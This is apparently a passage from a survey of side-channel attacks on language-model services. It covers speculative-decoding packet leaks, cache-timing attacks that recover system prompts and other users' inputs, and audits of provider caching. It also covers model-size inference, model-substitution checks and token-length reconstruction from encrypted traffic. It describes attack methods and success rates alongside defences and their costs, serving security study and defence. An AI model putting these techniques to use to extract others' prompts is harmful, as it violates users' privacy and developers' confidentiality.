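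The reason is that about 98% of GPT-4o's packets contained exactly two tokens, which left almost no variation to learn from. Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that this conflicts with the earlier ChatGPT results and suggest that OpenAI either uses further optimisations or rearranges its packets on purpose. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because Soleimani and colleagues also used token sizes. When *NetEcho* added the length of the text in each packet, its accuracy on GPT-4o rose to 73–81%. Text length is a different leak, which studies of encrypted traffic have examined in more depth.

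### Agreement is not reasoning

In speculative decoding, the large model makes one pass over the draft whether it accepts four tokens or none. A reply slows down when the model accepts fewer tokens per pass and so needs more passes per word. A slow stretch is therefore not evidence that the model did more processing to choose any particular word.

Acceptance shows that the large model and the source of the drafts agreed on the wording. Carlini and Nasr tested this by asking a model about a number hidden in its prompt. When the question was easy to understand, the delay revealed the answer only 56% of the time, because the small model could answer as well as the large one. When only the large model understood the question, the delay revealed the answer 97% of the time. The signal came from the gap in ability between the two models, so a better draft model would have changed it even if the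 large model had stayed the same.

Agreement also means something different in each scheme. A burst from REST shows that similar words are in the store, while a burst from LADE may only mean that the model is repeating itself. Rejections are just as ambiguous. The large model may have learned a fact that the small one hasn't, or it may have produced "begin" where the small one produced "start". At a high temperature, it may have sampled an unlikely word by chance.

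This doesn't reduce the privacy risk, because an observer can recognise a question by matching its burst pattern to a recording, without understanding the pattern. But it does limit what anyone could learn about the model itself. The same pattern could accompany a sound argument or a bad one, and none of these experiments tested whether it reveals why the large model chose its answer.

### Padding, grouping and fixed rates

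Wei and colleagues tested two defences against their own attack. Padding adds meaningless bytes to each packet to hide how many tokens it contains. Grouping holds back the tokens from several passes and sends them together. These are the results at temperature 0.8:

| Scheme | No defence | Up to 48 random bytes | Fixed size of 1,024 bytes | Grouping over 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | 65.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 9.2% |
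| BiLD | 49.2% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 11.2% |
| REST | 100% | 27.2% | 2.0% | 52% |

Only the fixed size brought all three schemes down to about the 2% expected from guessing. It also made the text in each packet 230 times larger, compared with five to eight times for random padding. Whole packets grow by a smaller factor because they also contain formatting data, and Carlini and Nasr found about 150 bytes of formatting around each token from Claude. If a packet carries 150 bytes of formatting and four or five of text, padding the text to 1,024 bytes makes the whole packet roughly eight times larger.

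The formatting also undermines random padding when it adds 150 bytes for every extra token, as it did with Claude, because up to 48 random bytes can't hide the difference between one token and two. The good results for random padding probably apply only where the formatting stays the same size however many tokens a packet holds.

Grouping adds no padding, but users wait longer between pieces of text. At 20 ms per pass, new words would appear every 0.4 s, which many people would tolerate. On a slower server the text would arrive in noticeable bursts, and REST would still leak about half the time.

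Carlini and Nasr proposed sending one token at fixed intervals, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. They estimated that a 10 ms interval would add almost no delay but increase traffic by 50–300%, while an 80 ms interval would increase traffic by less than 10% but delay each token by 4–13 ms. The 80 ms interval suited the models of 2024, but it allows only 12.5 tokens per second, less than a quarter of the 54 that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra. A provider using it today would lose most of the speed that drafting is meant to provide.

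A defence against one signal can leave another in place. Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same size, which hides the length of words, and still identified questions 40–50% of the time with LADE and about 80% with BiLD at low temperature. In the *NetEcho* tests, randomly duplicating packets to disguise the pattern lowered accuracy by only about 2 points on average until the duplicates exceeded a fifth of the traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude from their larger benchmark that a defence has to reshape sizes, timing and bursts together. For speculative decoding, the only way to remove the signal at its source is to stop drafting, but the provider then loses the two- to fivefold speedup.

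## Experiments on caches shared between users

A shared cache leaks information to other customers of the same service, who need only an ordinary account and a way to time their own requests. If a reply starts unusually soon, the server has probably already processed the same opening text, possibly for someone else.

### Why a hit is faster

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated how much time the server saves by reusing one token. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, on a GPU that performs 312 trillion operations per second, this gives:

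time for one missed token = 2 × 7 billion / 312 trillion per second ≈ 0.045 ms

On a hit, the GPU only loads the token's stored keys and values, about half a megabyte, which takes roughly 0.00035 ms. The time saved is too small to notice for one token, but adds up to about 90 ms for 2,000 tokens.

Measurements give similar figures. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) timed a model of that size under vLLM with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens. The first token took 149.6 ms on a cache miss and 32.8 ms on a hit. The gap was smaller with 1,447 shared tokens, where a miss took 104.1 ms and a hit took 38.7 ms.

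A semantic cache stores finished answers instead of keys and values. The software converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a new question's numbers are close enough to those of an old one, the cache returns the old answer. Two differently worded requests for a comedy film could get the same reply. A hit skips both prefill and decode, so it can take milliseconds where a miss takes seconds.

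Reusing cached text is harmless when the text came from the same customer. Every turn of a conversation repeats the previous turns, which Addagada identifies as the largest source of cache hits. Hits across customers mostly come from applications that put the same instructions before every user's text. The most exposed prompts are forms that are identical except for a name, a diagnosis or an account number.

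### Recovering instructions, questions and documents

Song, Pang and colleagues first targeted system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before a user's text. They ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model under SGLang on a local network and tried to tell from the delay whether a single token was in the cache. With one measurement, they detected 88% of hits and mistook 10% of misses for hits. Combining ten measurements raised the detection rate to 99% and cut the false alarm rate to 0.3%.

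They then tried to recover 200 system prompts from a public dataset, using a language model trained on the rest of the dataset to guess the words. The attack recovered much less text than the reported accuracy of 89% suggests, because that figure is for individual tokens. On the 100 prompts where it did best, it recovered an average of fewer than 12 tokens, about nine English words. The longest recovery was 81 tokens. Song, Pang and colleagues attribute the limit to the guessing model, not the timing signal. Each recovered token took 111 requests on average.

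For the semantic cache, they built a chatbot with GPTCache, an open-source program, and tested whether an attacker could learn that someone had asked about a named person with a particular illness. A single request detected 81.4% of these questions, and five requests detected 95.4%. With five requests, unrelated questions caused a false alarm only 0.5% of the time, but questions about the same person with a different illness did so 15.2% of the time. An attacker might therefore conclude that someone had asked about Alice's heart disease when the question was about her diabetes.

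In the most realistic test, Song, Pang and colleagues built a document summariser on DeepSeek's commercial API and, as is typical, sent all users' requests through the developer's single account. One user could tell with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-positive rate whether another had uploaded a particular document. The attacker needed a copy of the document, so the attack revealed another user's interest in it, not its contents. That could still matter to a law firm working on an unannounced merger. The documents were very long, at 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, which made the timing difference easy to see.

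### PromptPeek

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, recovered far more text by using a different signal. When requests are waiting, SGLang's default scheduler first serves the one with the longest match in the cache. The order in which replies come back can therefore reveal whether a guess was right, and the attacker doesn't have to measure a delay of a fraction of a millisecond. They tested this attack, PromptPeek, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model running on one GPU:

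| What the attacker knew | What the attacker wanted | Reported success | Average share of text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | The whole prompt | 95% | 81% |
| The user's input and the model's reply | The template around the input | 98% | 91% |
| The template | The user's input | 99% | 99% |

The success rates count partial recoveries. On fill-in-the-blank prompts, an attacker without prior knowledge succeeded 87% of the time by this measure but recovered the complete prompt in only 56 of 180 cases. An attacker who knew the template recovered the complete input in 170 of 180 cases.

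Attackers with prior knowledge also needed far fewer guesses. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. In another case, an attacker who knew the template recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests. This is a realistic threat because everyone who uses an application may know its template, and what users enter in the blanks is often the most private part of the prompt.

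The assumption of a quiet server is harder to defend. The figures in the table come from tests with one user besides the attacker. In a separate test, the attack still recovered nearly whole prompts with up to 200 users, but together those users sent less than one request per second. Beyond 200 users, the recovered text got shorter because new requests used up the cache's memory and pushed older text out. A large service also spreads its work over many GPUs, and the attacker's request must reach the GPU that holds the victim's text. Wu and colleagues ran all their experiments locally and left tests on public clouds for later work.

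Yan and Zhang have since repeated the timing attack from *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* on three models. It recovered 92.4% of its targets on a model with 14 billion parameters, 33.4% on one with 8 billion and 6.2% on one with 1.8 billion. A newer attack based on the order of replies recovered 68% to 82% on all three. The order of replies can therefore reveal a match even on a small model, where the timing signal is weak.

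### What a hit reveals

A hit in the KV cache shows that the server has already processed a request with exactly the same opening, but it doesn't identify the sender, who may even have been the attacker. Wu et al. note that an attacker would struggle to tell users apart unless the prompt contained a name or account number, or the attacker knew that a particular colleague used a certain template.

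An attacker also can't tell from a hit how the model judged the text. Prefill comes before the reply, so the stored keys and values are the same whether the model answers or refuses. A semantic cache returns the old answer, which may well show how the model responded, but the attacker learns that by reading the answer, not from its timing.

A cache miss is even weaker evidence, because the server may never have received the text, may have deleted it to free memory, or may have cached it on another machine.

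How much an attacker can learn from a cache hit depends on how much they already know. vLLM normally stores text in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses a block only if all 16 match. Addagada calculates that guessing an unknown block would mean searching about 10⁸³ combinations. If the attacker knows the template and is missing only an eight-digit account number, there are 10⁸ possibilities, and checking one suspected number takes a single request. Large blocks therefore protect free text much better than they protect forms, although this conclusion comes from a calculation rather than an experiment.

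### The vLLM advisory

The vLLM project published a security advisory about the timing leak in May 2025. According to the copy in OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), an observer could distinguish cache hits from misses with an AUC of 0.99 when the shared opening was eight tokens long. Another copy, Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, gives an AUC of 0.571 for one token. That is barely better than chance, though the advisory describes it as enough to "reasonably distinguish" the two. The advisory rates the severity as low.

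The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), lists the problem as patched in vLLM 0.9.0. However, upgrading does not by itself separate customers, because operators have to use a setting called `cache_salt`, which provides isolation that Pennas and colleagues describe as optional. The setting mixes an extra value into the label under which the server stores each block. If two customers have different values, their identical texts get different labels and never match. Each block's label also depends on the one before it, so changing the first label changes every label after it.

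Commercial providers usually separate caches by organisation, account or project. This doesn't protect the users of one application from each other if the developer sends all their requests through a single account, as in the DeepSeek test.

### Defences and their costs

Research on defences in 2026 has mostly looked for ways to keep some of the speed of a shared cache. The evidence for them varies in quality:

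| Defence | How it works | Evidence that it stops attacks | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | Customers never reuse each other's text | Running server: attacks succeed 0–1% of the time | Running server: first token takes 44–46% longer on a 14-billion-parameter model |
| CacheSolidarity | Customers share common openings but not what follows | Simulated attacks: about 96% of prompts protected | Running server: within 5–10% of unrestricted sharing |
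| Mirage | The server delays replies when a user seems to be guessing | Running server: attacks succeed 0–0.4% of the time | Running server: within 1.5% of no defence for public prompts |
| Boundary salting | Customers share text up to the point where private text begins | Argument only | Estimate: keeps about 93% of the time saved |

Full separation hurts performance more when different users send similar prompts. In tests by Pennas and colleagues, it had almost no effect when users repeated only their own prompts, but it removed every cache hit when users sent prompts similar to each other's and never repeated their own. The performance loss also grows when the server is busy. Yan and Zhang found that a server with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests per second, while one running Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many.

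Addagada's system, KVGov, separates customers by using a secret value for each. In simulation, it cut the success rate of three published attacks from 100% to 0%, but Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works. Clearing the cache at the end of each session gave a more informative result, with two of the attacks still succeeding 19.5% and 9.8% of the time. Even this result is only a rough guide, because the simulation uses fixed delays and models PromptPeek as comparing response times instead of the order of replies.

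### Selective isolation

CacheSolidarity, which another version of the paper calls PrefixWall, records which user created each piece of cached text. When a second user reuses a piece, the system flags it. From then on, other users can reuse the text up to that point but not the first user's text beyond it. For example, two customers could share an application's instructions without sharing the names that follow.

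On a running vLLM server, this allowed up to 70% more reuse than full separation and cut latency by up to 30%. The checks added only 0.007 ms per request. The system can switch itself off when the server is so busy that hits and misses take about the same time. In a ten-minute test, a cautious setting for this switch stopped every attack.

The protection starts only after a second user has reused the text, so it can't stop an attacker who guesses correctly the first time. It also doesn't cover a secret in the first block. Pennas and colleagues estimated how often an attacker's first guess would be right by having a language model guess hidden words in four public datasets. The model's first guess was right for 3.24% of prompts on average. The risk is probably higher when an attacker already suspects a particular fact, because confirming it takes only one correct guess. Pennas and colleagues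 recommend full separation for anyone who needs absolute security.

### The guarantee offered by Mirage

Mirage keeps the cache shared and counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. The first continuation gets a reply at normal speed. If the user quickly tries a second, Mirage delays the replies so that cache hits look like slow misses. It delays every token of a reply by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't change, and the GPU can work on other requests during the delay.

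In one test, the delay raised the median time to first token from about 150 ms to 418 ms. Honest users could also trigger the delay. For example, a doctor who asked two different questions about the same patient record in quick succession would probably wait longer for the second answer.

Yan and Zhang prove a lower limit on the number of guesses an attacker needs. If each undelayed guess reveals at most one bit, and the attacker wants to be almost certain of the answer, the limit is approximately:

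guesses ≥ N + (H − N) / δ

H is the attacker's uncertainty about the secret in bits, and N is the number of guesses answered without a delay. δ measures how distinguishable hits and misses are after the delay, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). For a secret with a million equally likely values, H is about 20. With N = 1 and Yan and Zhang's estimate of δ = 0.06, an attacker needs at least 318 guesses, compared with 20 if every guess revealed a full bit.

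The proof's guarantee depends on an accurate value of δ, which Yan and Zhang estimated with a classifier that reached an AUC of 0.53. Another of their classifiers, which used the gaps between tokens, reached 0.63 on the 14-billion-parameter model. The same rough conversion then gives δ = 0.26, which lowers the limit to about 75 guesses. A better classifier could lower it further. The guarantee also fails if Mirage doesn't recognise an opening as sensitive or counts related guesses under different openings.

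### Deciding what to share

Addagada argues that full separation sacrifices more speed than necessary, because a match on instructions that everyone shares doesn't distinguish one customer from another. Boundary salting would therefore separate customers only from the point where their prompts differ. The 93% estimate assumes 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones. With 1,500 shared tokens, the estimate falls to 63%. vLLM's current setting can only separate customers from the first token, so operators would have to change the software to use boundary salting.

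Someone must also decide where the private text begins. Addagada treats this as a policy decision, which an operator could base on a scan for personal information or on rules about who may share what. Putting a customer-specific identifier at the start of a prompt prevents nearly all reuse between customers, even on software with no isolation setting, while putting long common instructions first allows the most reuse and creates the clearest timing signal.

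The paper's broader policy calculation is less convincing. It concludes that sharing a cache with everyone remains the better strategy until 31.6% of users are attackers, but this result depends on four values for benefits and drawbacks that the paper doesn't derive from measurements. An average over all users is also a poor guide for medical or financial services, where one attacker can do serious harm.

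Salting does not protect a semantic cache, which matches questions by similarity rather than by label. An operator could give each customer a separate store of answers. Song, Pang and colleagues instead propose removing names and other personal details before comparing questions. This added about 6 ms to a hit that normally took 140 ms, but they did not test whether the attack still worked.

Yan and Zhang tested a version of Mirage against attacks on a semantic cache, using questions on 40 medical topics. Without Mirage, an attacker could correctly tell 99.2% of the time whether someone had asked about a topic. Mirage reduced this to 47–54%, about the same as guessing.

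## Timing audits of commercial services

Researchers who test a cache attack in a laboratory run the server themselves, so they know which requests hit the cache and can keep other traffic away. An auditor of a commercial service has only a customer's access, so they don't know the load, the hardware or how requests are routed, and they have no log to check their guesses against. They can still send requests under two conditions and test whether the response times differ by more than chance.

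In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran timing audits of 17 providers in September and early October 2024 to find out which services cached prompts and whether one customer's request could speed up another customer's. They used their own accounts for both customers, so the audit exposed nobody else's text.

### The test for a shared cache

Each test compared two sets of 250 response times. For one set, the auditors sent random letters that the service had almost certainly never received before, so every request should have been a cache miss. For the other, they sent a prompt and then a second one with the same opening, which could produce a cache hit. The second prompt came from the same account, another account in the same organisation, or an unrelated account, depending on the kind of sharing they were testing. They collected the timings in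 random order so that changes in load would affect both sets.

If the service has no cache at that level, both sets come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = the largest value of F_hit(t) − F_miss(t) over all times t

F(t) is the share of responses that arrived within time t. If 70% of the possible hits arrived within 0.3 s but only 10% of the misses did, D is at least 0.6. The test doesn't require the curves to have a particular shape, so it suits network timings, which occasionally include very long delays.

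The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that wide if caching made no difference. The auditors reported caching only when the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, and they divided that threshold further when they ran several versions of a test. Because they audited 22 models, the usual 5% threshold would have produced about one false positive on average even if no provider cached anything. At 10⁻⁸, the chance of even one false positive in the first round was about one in five million.

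### What the audit found

The audit detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers on at least one model: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, which matched what both companies had documented.

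The audit could also miss a cache, as it did with DeepSeek. The service reported how many tokens came from its cache, which confirmed that the auditors' requests were producing hits, but the auditors found no significant difference in response times. The strict threshold limits false alarms but doesn't prevent misses, so a negative result is weak evidence that a service doesn't cache.

One timing may not be enough to recognise a hit, even when 250 pairs of timings show a significant difference. Gu and colleagues measured how well single timings identify hits using average precision, which would be about 0.5 for random guesses here. Most services scored around 0.8, and the scores ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. These results were for prompts of 5,000 tokens, and accuracy fell to chance as prompts got shorter. In laboratory tests by Pennas and colleagues, larger models leaked more clearly than small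 ones, but on Fireworks they did not. Providers probably run larger models on more GPUs, which would offset the extra computation.

The auditors could not recover other people's prompts. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and they considered the extraction attacks published at the time unlikely to work outside a laboratory. The realistic risk was that a stranger could check a guess about a long prompt.

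Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

### From a faster reply to a model's design

The audit also revealed unpublished information about the design of that embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Embedding models come in two main designs. In a decoder-only Transformer, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, while in an encoder it depends on the whole text.

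Whether a server can reuse cached work on a prompt's opening when the ending changes depends on the model's architecture. In a decoder-only model, the keys and values for the opening stay the same whatever follows, so the server can reuse them. In an encoder, a different ending changes the opening's keys and values, so the server has to compute everything again. Gu and colleagues sent OpenAI's model prompts with the same opening and different endings, and the replies still came back faster, so the model couldn't be an encoder.

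The auditors ruled out another explanation, that the service had recognised a similar prompt and returned an old result, by checking that the embedding changed when the prompt's ending did. Their conclusion assumes that the model is a Transformer, which is safe to assume of a modern embedding model.

This inference is stronger than Epoch AI's reading of latency curves because it depends on whether reuse happens, not on the exact size of a delay. The output also supported it. When Gu and colleagues repeated an identical prompt, the numbers in the fast replies usually differed from those in the normal replies by about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ each. They suspect that the cache stored its contents at lower precision.

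Separating customers' caches doesn't hide a model's design, since anyone can run this test from a single account. To hide it, a provider would have to turn off caching or delay responses that hit the cache.

### Who shares a cache in 2026

Providers' policies have changed a good deal since the audit. OpenAI, Microsoft and Fireworks AI, three of the seven providers that shared caches between unrelated users in 2024, now document separate caches for different customers. Google Cloud does too, as does Anthropic in its *Prompt caching* guide. DeepSeek (2024) promised each user an isolated cache when it introduced the feature, and its current guide, *Context Caching*, describes how the service reports cache hits.

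| Provider | Who can share a cache | Does the interface report cached tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in the same organisation and processing region | Yes |
| Anthropic | Users in the same workspace, or the same organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | Yes |
| Google Cloud | Users in the same project | Yes |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Users in the same subscription | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Nobody outside the account | Yes |
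| Fireworks AI | Users of the same account; everyone using a dedicated deployment, by default | Yes, for dedicated deployments |

Caching has also become more common. Gu and colleagues detected no caching on Mistral's models in 2024, but Mistral AI's *Prompt caching* guide now lists a 90% discount on cached tokens. DeepInfra, another of the seven, now reports cached tokens with each response.

OpenAI and Google Cloud also advise on protecting users who share a developer's account. OpenAI lets developers assign each user a separate key, partly to prevent what it calls "cache-hit probing". Google Cloud tells developers to limit cached data to each user's session.

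A visible count of cached tokens makes such probing easier, because it gives anyone who can see it an exact number instead of a noisy delay. GPT-5.6 and later OpenAI models make probing harder. By default, they cache text only up to the end of a message, so a guess that matches only part of a message doesn't produce a hit. They also cache nothing shorter than 1,024 tokens. Azure, however, can now keep cached text for 24 hours, compared with at most an hour for its in-memory cache, which gives a colleague on the same account more time to test a guess.

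Reading the reported count takes an auditor much less work than collecting hundreds of timings, but the count comes from the company under audit. OpenAI also warns that a discount for cached tokens doesn't guarantee that the server reused stored work or replied sooner. Auditors can still use timing to check independently whether a documented boundary exists.

### Estimating a model's size

The embedding test answered a yes-or-no question about a model's design, whereas *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to estimate a model's dimensions. Its method, NightVision, needs only the response time and the log probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. Earlier methods relied on richer outputs that most major providers have since restricted.

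NightVision first estimates the hidden dimension d, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. This step doesn't use timing. The model computes its scores for the entire vocabulary from one such list, so the scores can vary in at most d independent ways, however many prompts an observer tries. NightVision estimates the number of independent ways by statistically analyzing many log probabilities.

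Timing comes in when NightVision estimates the depth, L, which is the number of layers in the model. For long prompts, Ellis and colleagues use the approximation

time to first token ≈ α + βLℓ²d

where ℓ is the prompt's length in tokens. They fit α and β on open models of known design, insert the estimate of d, and solve for L. The quadratic term is the same effect that Epoch AI measured as γ, which combines β, L and d in one number. A timing curve can't separate the three by itself. NightVision therefore gets d from another source and assumes that β is the same for the target as for the reference models. If the target ran on hardware twice as fast, β would be half as large, and the estimated depth would also be half the true value.

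The parameter count then follows from the usual proportions of such models. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, it is approximately

parameters ≈ 2Vd + 13Ld²

where V is the size of the vocabulary. For 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the second term gives about 7 billion, most of that model's 8 billion parameters.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average and exact for four models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the average error was about 53% for both depth and parameter count, even when the method was given the true hidden dimension. An error of that size would put the estimate for a 10-billion-parameter model at about 5 or 15 billion. Such estimates could distinguish a small model from a very large one, but not neighbouring sizes in a product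 range.

The method failed in several cases:

- Below 3 billion parameters, errors in depth and parameter count often exceeded 100%, because the quadratic term no longer dominated the delay.
- Two of IBM's Granite models couldn't accept prompts long enough for the formula to apply.
- The Qwen3.5 family followed a different line from the other models, so the shared value of β didn't fit.

Current commercial models could cause the same problem. Epoch AI found no measurable curvature for Claude Sonnet 5, and the formula cannot estimate depth without it.

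The researchers ran all these tests on their own servers. They calibrated the method for a known combination of hardware and software and haven't tested the timing estimates across varied serving environments. The log-probability step takes a median of about 400 billion tokens per target. On a service that charged $8 per million input tokens, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5.2, that would cost $3.2 million. The timing step takes 10 million tokens, or $80 at the same price. A larger budget barely improves the timing estimate, because its weak point is the assumption about the server.

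### Checking which model a provider runs

Most customers care more about whether they are getting the model they pay for than about its depth. A provider can save money by secretly running a smaller model or a quantised one, which stores its weights at lower precision. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of endpoints failed an identity check.

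The main audits for model substitution examine what the model wrote, although timing seems a natural check because a smaller model usually writes faster. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of checks, none based on latency, and found that text was also weaker evidence than it first appears. Classifiers that can tell different models apart by their writing were at chance, between 49% and 52%, when distinguishing a model from its quantised version. Asking the model its name didn't reveal quantisation either, and a hidden instruction could change the answer. A statistical comparison of outputs also fell to about chance when only 20% of the replies came from the quantised version.

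*API-TAIL*, a newer audit, does better by separating two kinds of change. An honest provider may use a different temperature or add its own instructions, and this shifts all the replies together. A provider that sends a few requests to another model produces individual replies that look out of place. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores each reply as

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

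where surprise measures how unlikely the claimed model finds the words. The audit adjusts for the shift in the whole batch and then counts the replies with z above 3.

On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. To test detection, they mixed in replies from cheaper models. When 10% of 200 requests went to the substitute, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it never detected the substitution. The audit requires a local copy of the claimed model, so it cannot test services such as GPT and Claude.

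IRIS, the audit by Zhang and colleagues, avoids that requirement. It prompts a service for random numbers or strings, in which each model has characteristic biases, and compares them with samples from a trusted endpoint. When 30% of requests went to another model, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that differed enough to test. In a live comparison of providers that advertised the same model, it found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs.

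Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to quantisation and to the low-level software that runs the model, so that last figure doesn't mean that 14 providers were cheating. Whether a quantised copy still counts as the advertised model depends partly on the definition. *API-TAIL*, for example, treats 8-bit weights as legitimate.

### Why latency alone is weak evidence

The biggest problem for a timing audit is the lack of a reference speed. An auditor with the weights of an open model can generate sample text on their own hardware, and text from the provider's copy should be similar. But the model's speed on the auditor's hardware is a poor guide to its speed on the provider's, which also depends on batching, speculative decoding and load from other customers. Auditors can't run a closed model themselves, so they don't have even that guide.

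Legitimate changes in a service can also affect timing more than a model substitution does. In tests by Barazandeh and colleagues, load alone roughly halved the speed of a single model. Partial substitution is even harder to detect, because the correction that *API-TAIL* uses has no obvious equivalent for timing. Queues delay individual requests, so ordinary noise takes the same form as the timing differences that partial substitution causes.

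A dishonest provider could also easily defeat the check by delaying the output of a small, fast model, which takes almost no computation and keeps most of the savings. Speeding up a large model is much harder, so an implausibly fast reply might be worth investigating, but speculative decoding and new hardware keep changing how fast a large model can plausibly run.

Timing can still show a customer that something has changed and that a more demanding check is worthwhile. Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities were the most sensitive software check, though they vary slightly between machines and many services don't return them. The most robust option was a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that can prove which software and weights it is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it increased the time to the first token by 16% and reduced total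 output by less than 3%. The provider must agree to install it, and the customer must trust the hardware's manufacturer.

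## Studies of encrypted network traffic

A network observer only records other people's encrypted conversations, whereas an auditor of a commercial service times their own requests. Researchers have shown that packet sizes and timing can reveal a conversation's topic, the model behind it or the kind of tool a person is using. Under favourable conditions, this information can also reveal some of the words.

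### What encryption leaves visible

Chat services usually encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web browsing. TLS makes each message unreadable but barely changes its length. *Whisper Leak* gives the relation for the ciphers in common use:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Encrypted traffic reveals its size and timing even when the encryption has no flaw. The network needs the number and order of the bytes to deliver them, and anyone along the route can record when they pass.

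An observer of a streamed reply gets a series of sizes and arrival times. If a service sends each token separately, the sentence "I need more details about your rash." produces the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, because a token usually includes the space before the word. The prompt normally travels as a single message, so the observer learns only its total length.

### From word lengths to sentences

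Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, were the first to reconstruct text from such a series of token lengths. Lengths alone leave too many possibilities. For example, there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. But chat assistants write predictably, especially at the start of a reply, so Weiss and colleagues trained a language model on GPT-4's replies to guess text from token lengths. They tested it on 10,000 other replies.

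They summarised the result as reconstructing 27% of responses and inferring the topic of 53%. An earlier version of the paper gave 29% and 55%. All four figures are for the first segment of a reply, which is roughly its first sentence. The results for whole replies were lower:

| Part of the reply | Topic inferred | Close reconstruction | Every character right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 53% | 27% | 13% |
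| Whole reply | 38% | 9% | 1% |

The label "topic inferred" is also generous. Software scored how similar each guess was in meaning to the original, and any score above 0.5 out of 1 counted. Weiss and colleagues chose that threshold after asking 100 people to judge 50 examples. In one success, which scored 0.66, the original sentence was about alcohol harming liver function and the guess was about alcohol harming sleep patterns. An eavesdropper would have learned that someone had asked about alcohol but would have been wrong about the medical problem.

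On recorded traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft, the attack's success rate for the first segment ranged from 18% to 53%. It was lowest for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. On topics missing from the training data, the rate fell from 53% to 28%. When the researchers trained their model on general web text instead of GPT-4's replies, it succeeded only 5% of the time, so the attack depended heavily on learning how the assistant tends to write.

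Most of the companies the researchers contacted fixed the leak within a month, but Anthropic, Perplexity and two smaller companies didn't reply to messages sent over six weeks. The fixes were incomplete. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues reported in October 2025 that OpenAI padded traffic from its website but not from its API, and that only one of seven common ways of building a chat application had full protection. Their classifiers identified the topic of medical and legal conversations with about 90% accuracy.

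They also reconstructed whole conversations with an average success rate of 95%, though a reconstruction again needed only 50% similarity to count as a success. The observer had also recorded many sample conversations with the same specialised application, where users probably ask similar questions.

### Recognising one topic

In *Whisper Leak*, published in November 2025, Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on a single topic, the legality of money laundering, across 28 commercial models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, asked each one 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They held back 20 of the versions for the final test.

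The detectors were scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of target conversations that the detector catches). A perfect detector would score 100%, and a random one about 50%, because about half of the test conversations were targets.

Thirteen of the 28 models scored at least 98%, and 17 scored at least 97%. The paper's text reports 17 above 98%, which doesn't match its detailed results. Google's Gemini models scored 82–84% and Amazon's Nova models 71–78%.

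The test was easier than real surveillance because all 100 target prompts were versions of one question. Most have much the same answer, so a detector could do well by recognising that answer. A topic such as political protest covers hundreds of different questions. The conversations hardest to rule out would be on neighbouring subjects, and a random sample from Quora contains few of those. McDonald and Bar Or didn't test a broader topic.

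### One conversation in ten thousand

Sensitive conversations are probably much rarer than refusals, so false alarms are an even bigger problem here. Suppose one conversation out of 10,001 is about the target topic. A detector catches it every time but also flags 0.1% of the others. It then raises one correct alert and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false ones, so ten of its eleven alerts are wrong. In general:

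precision = recall / (recall + false-alarm rate × number of other conversations per target)

For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.01%, even with perfect recall.

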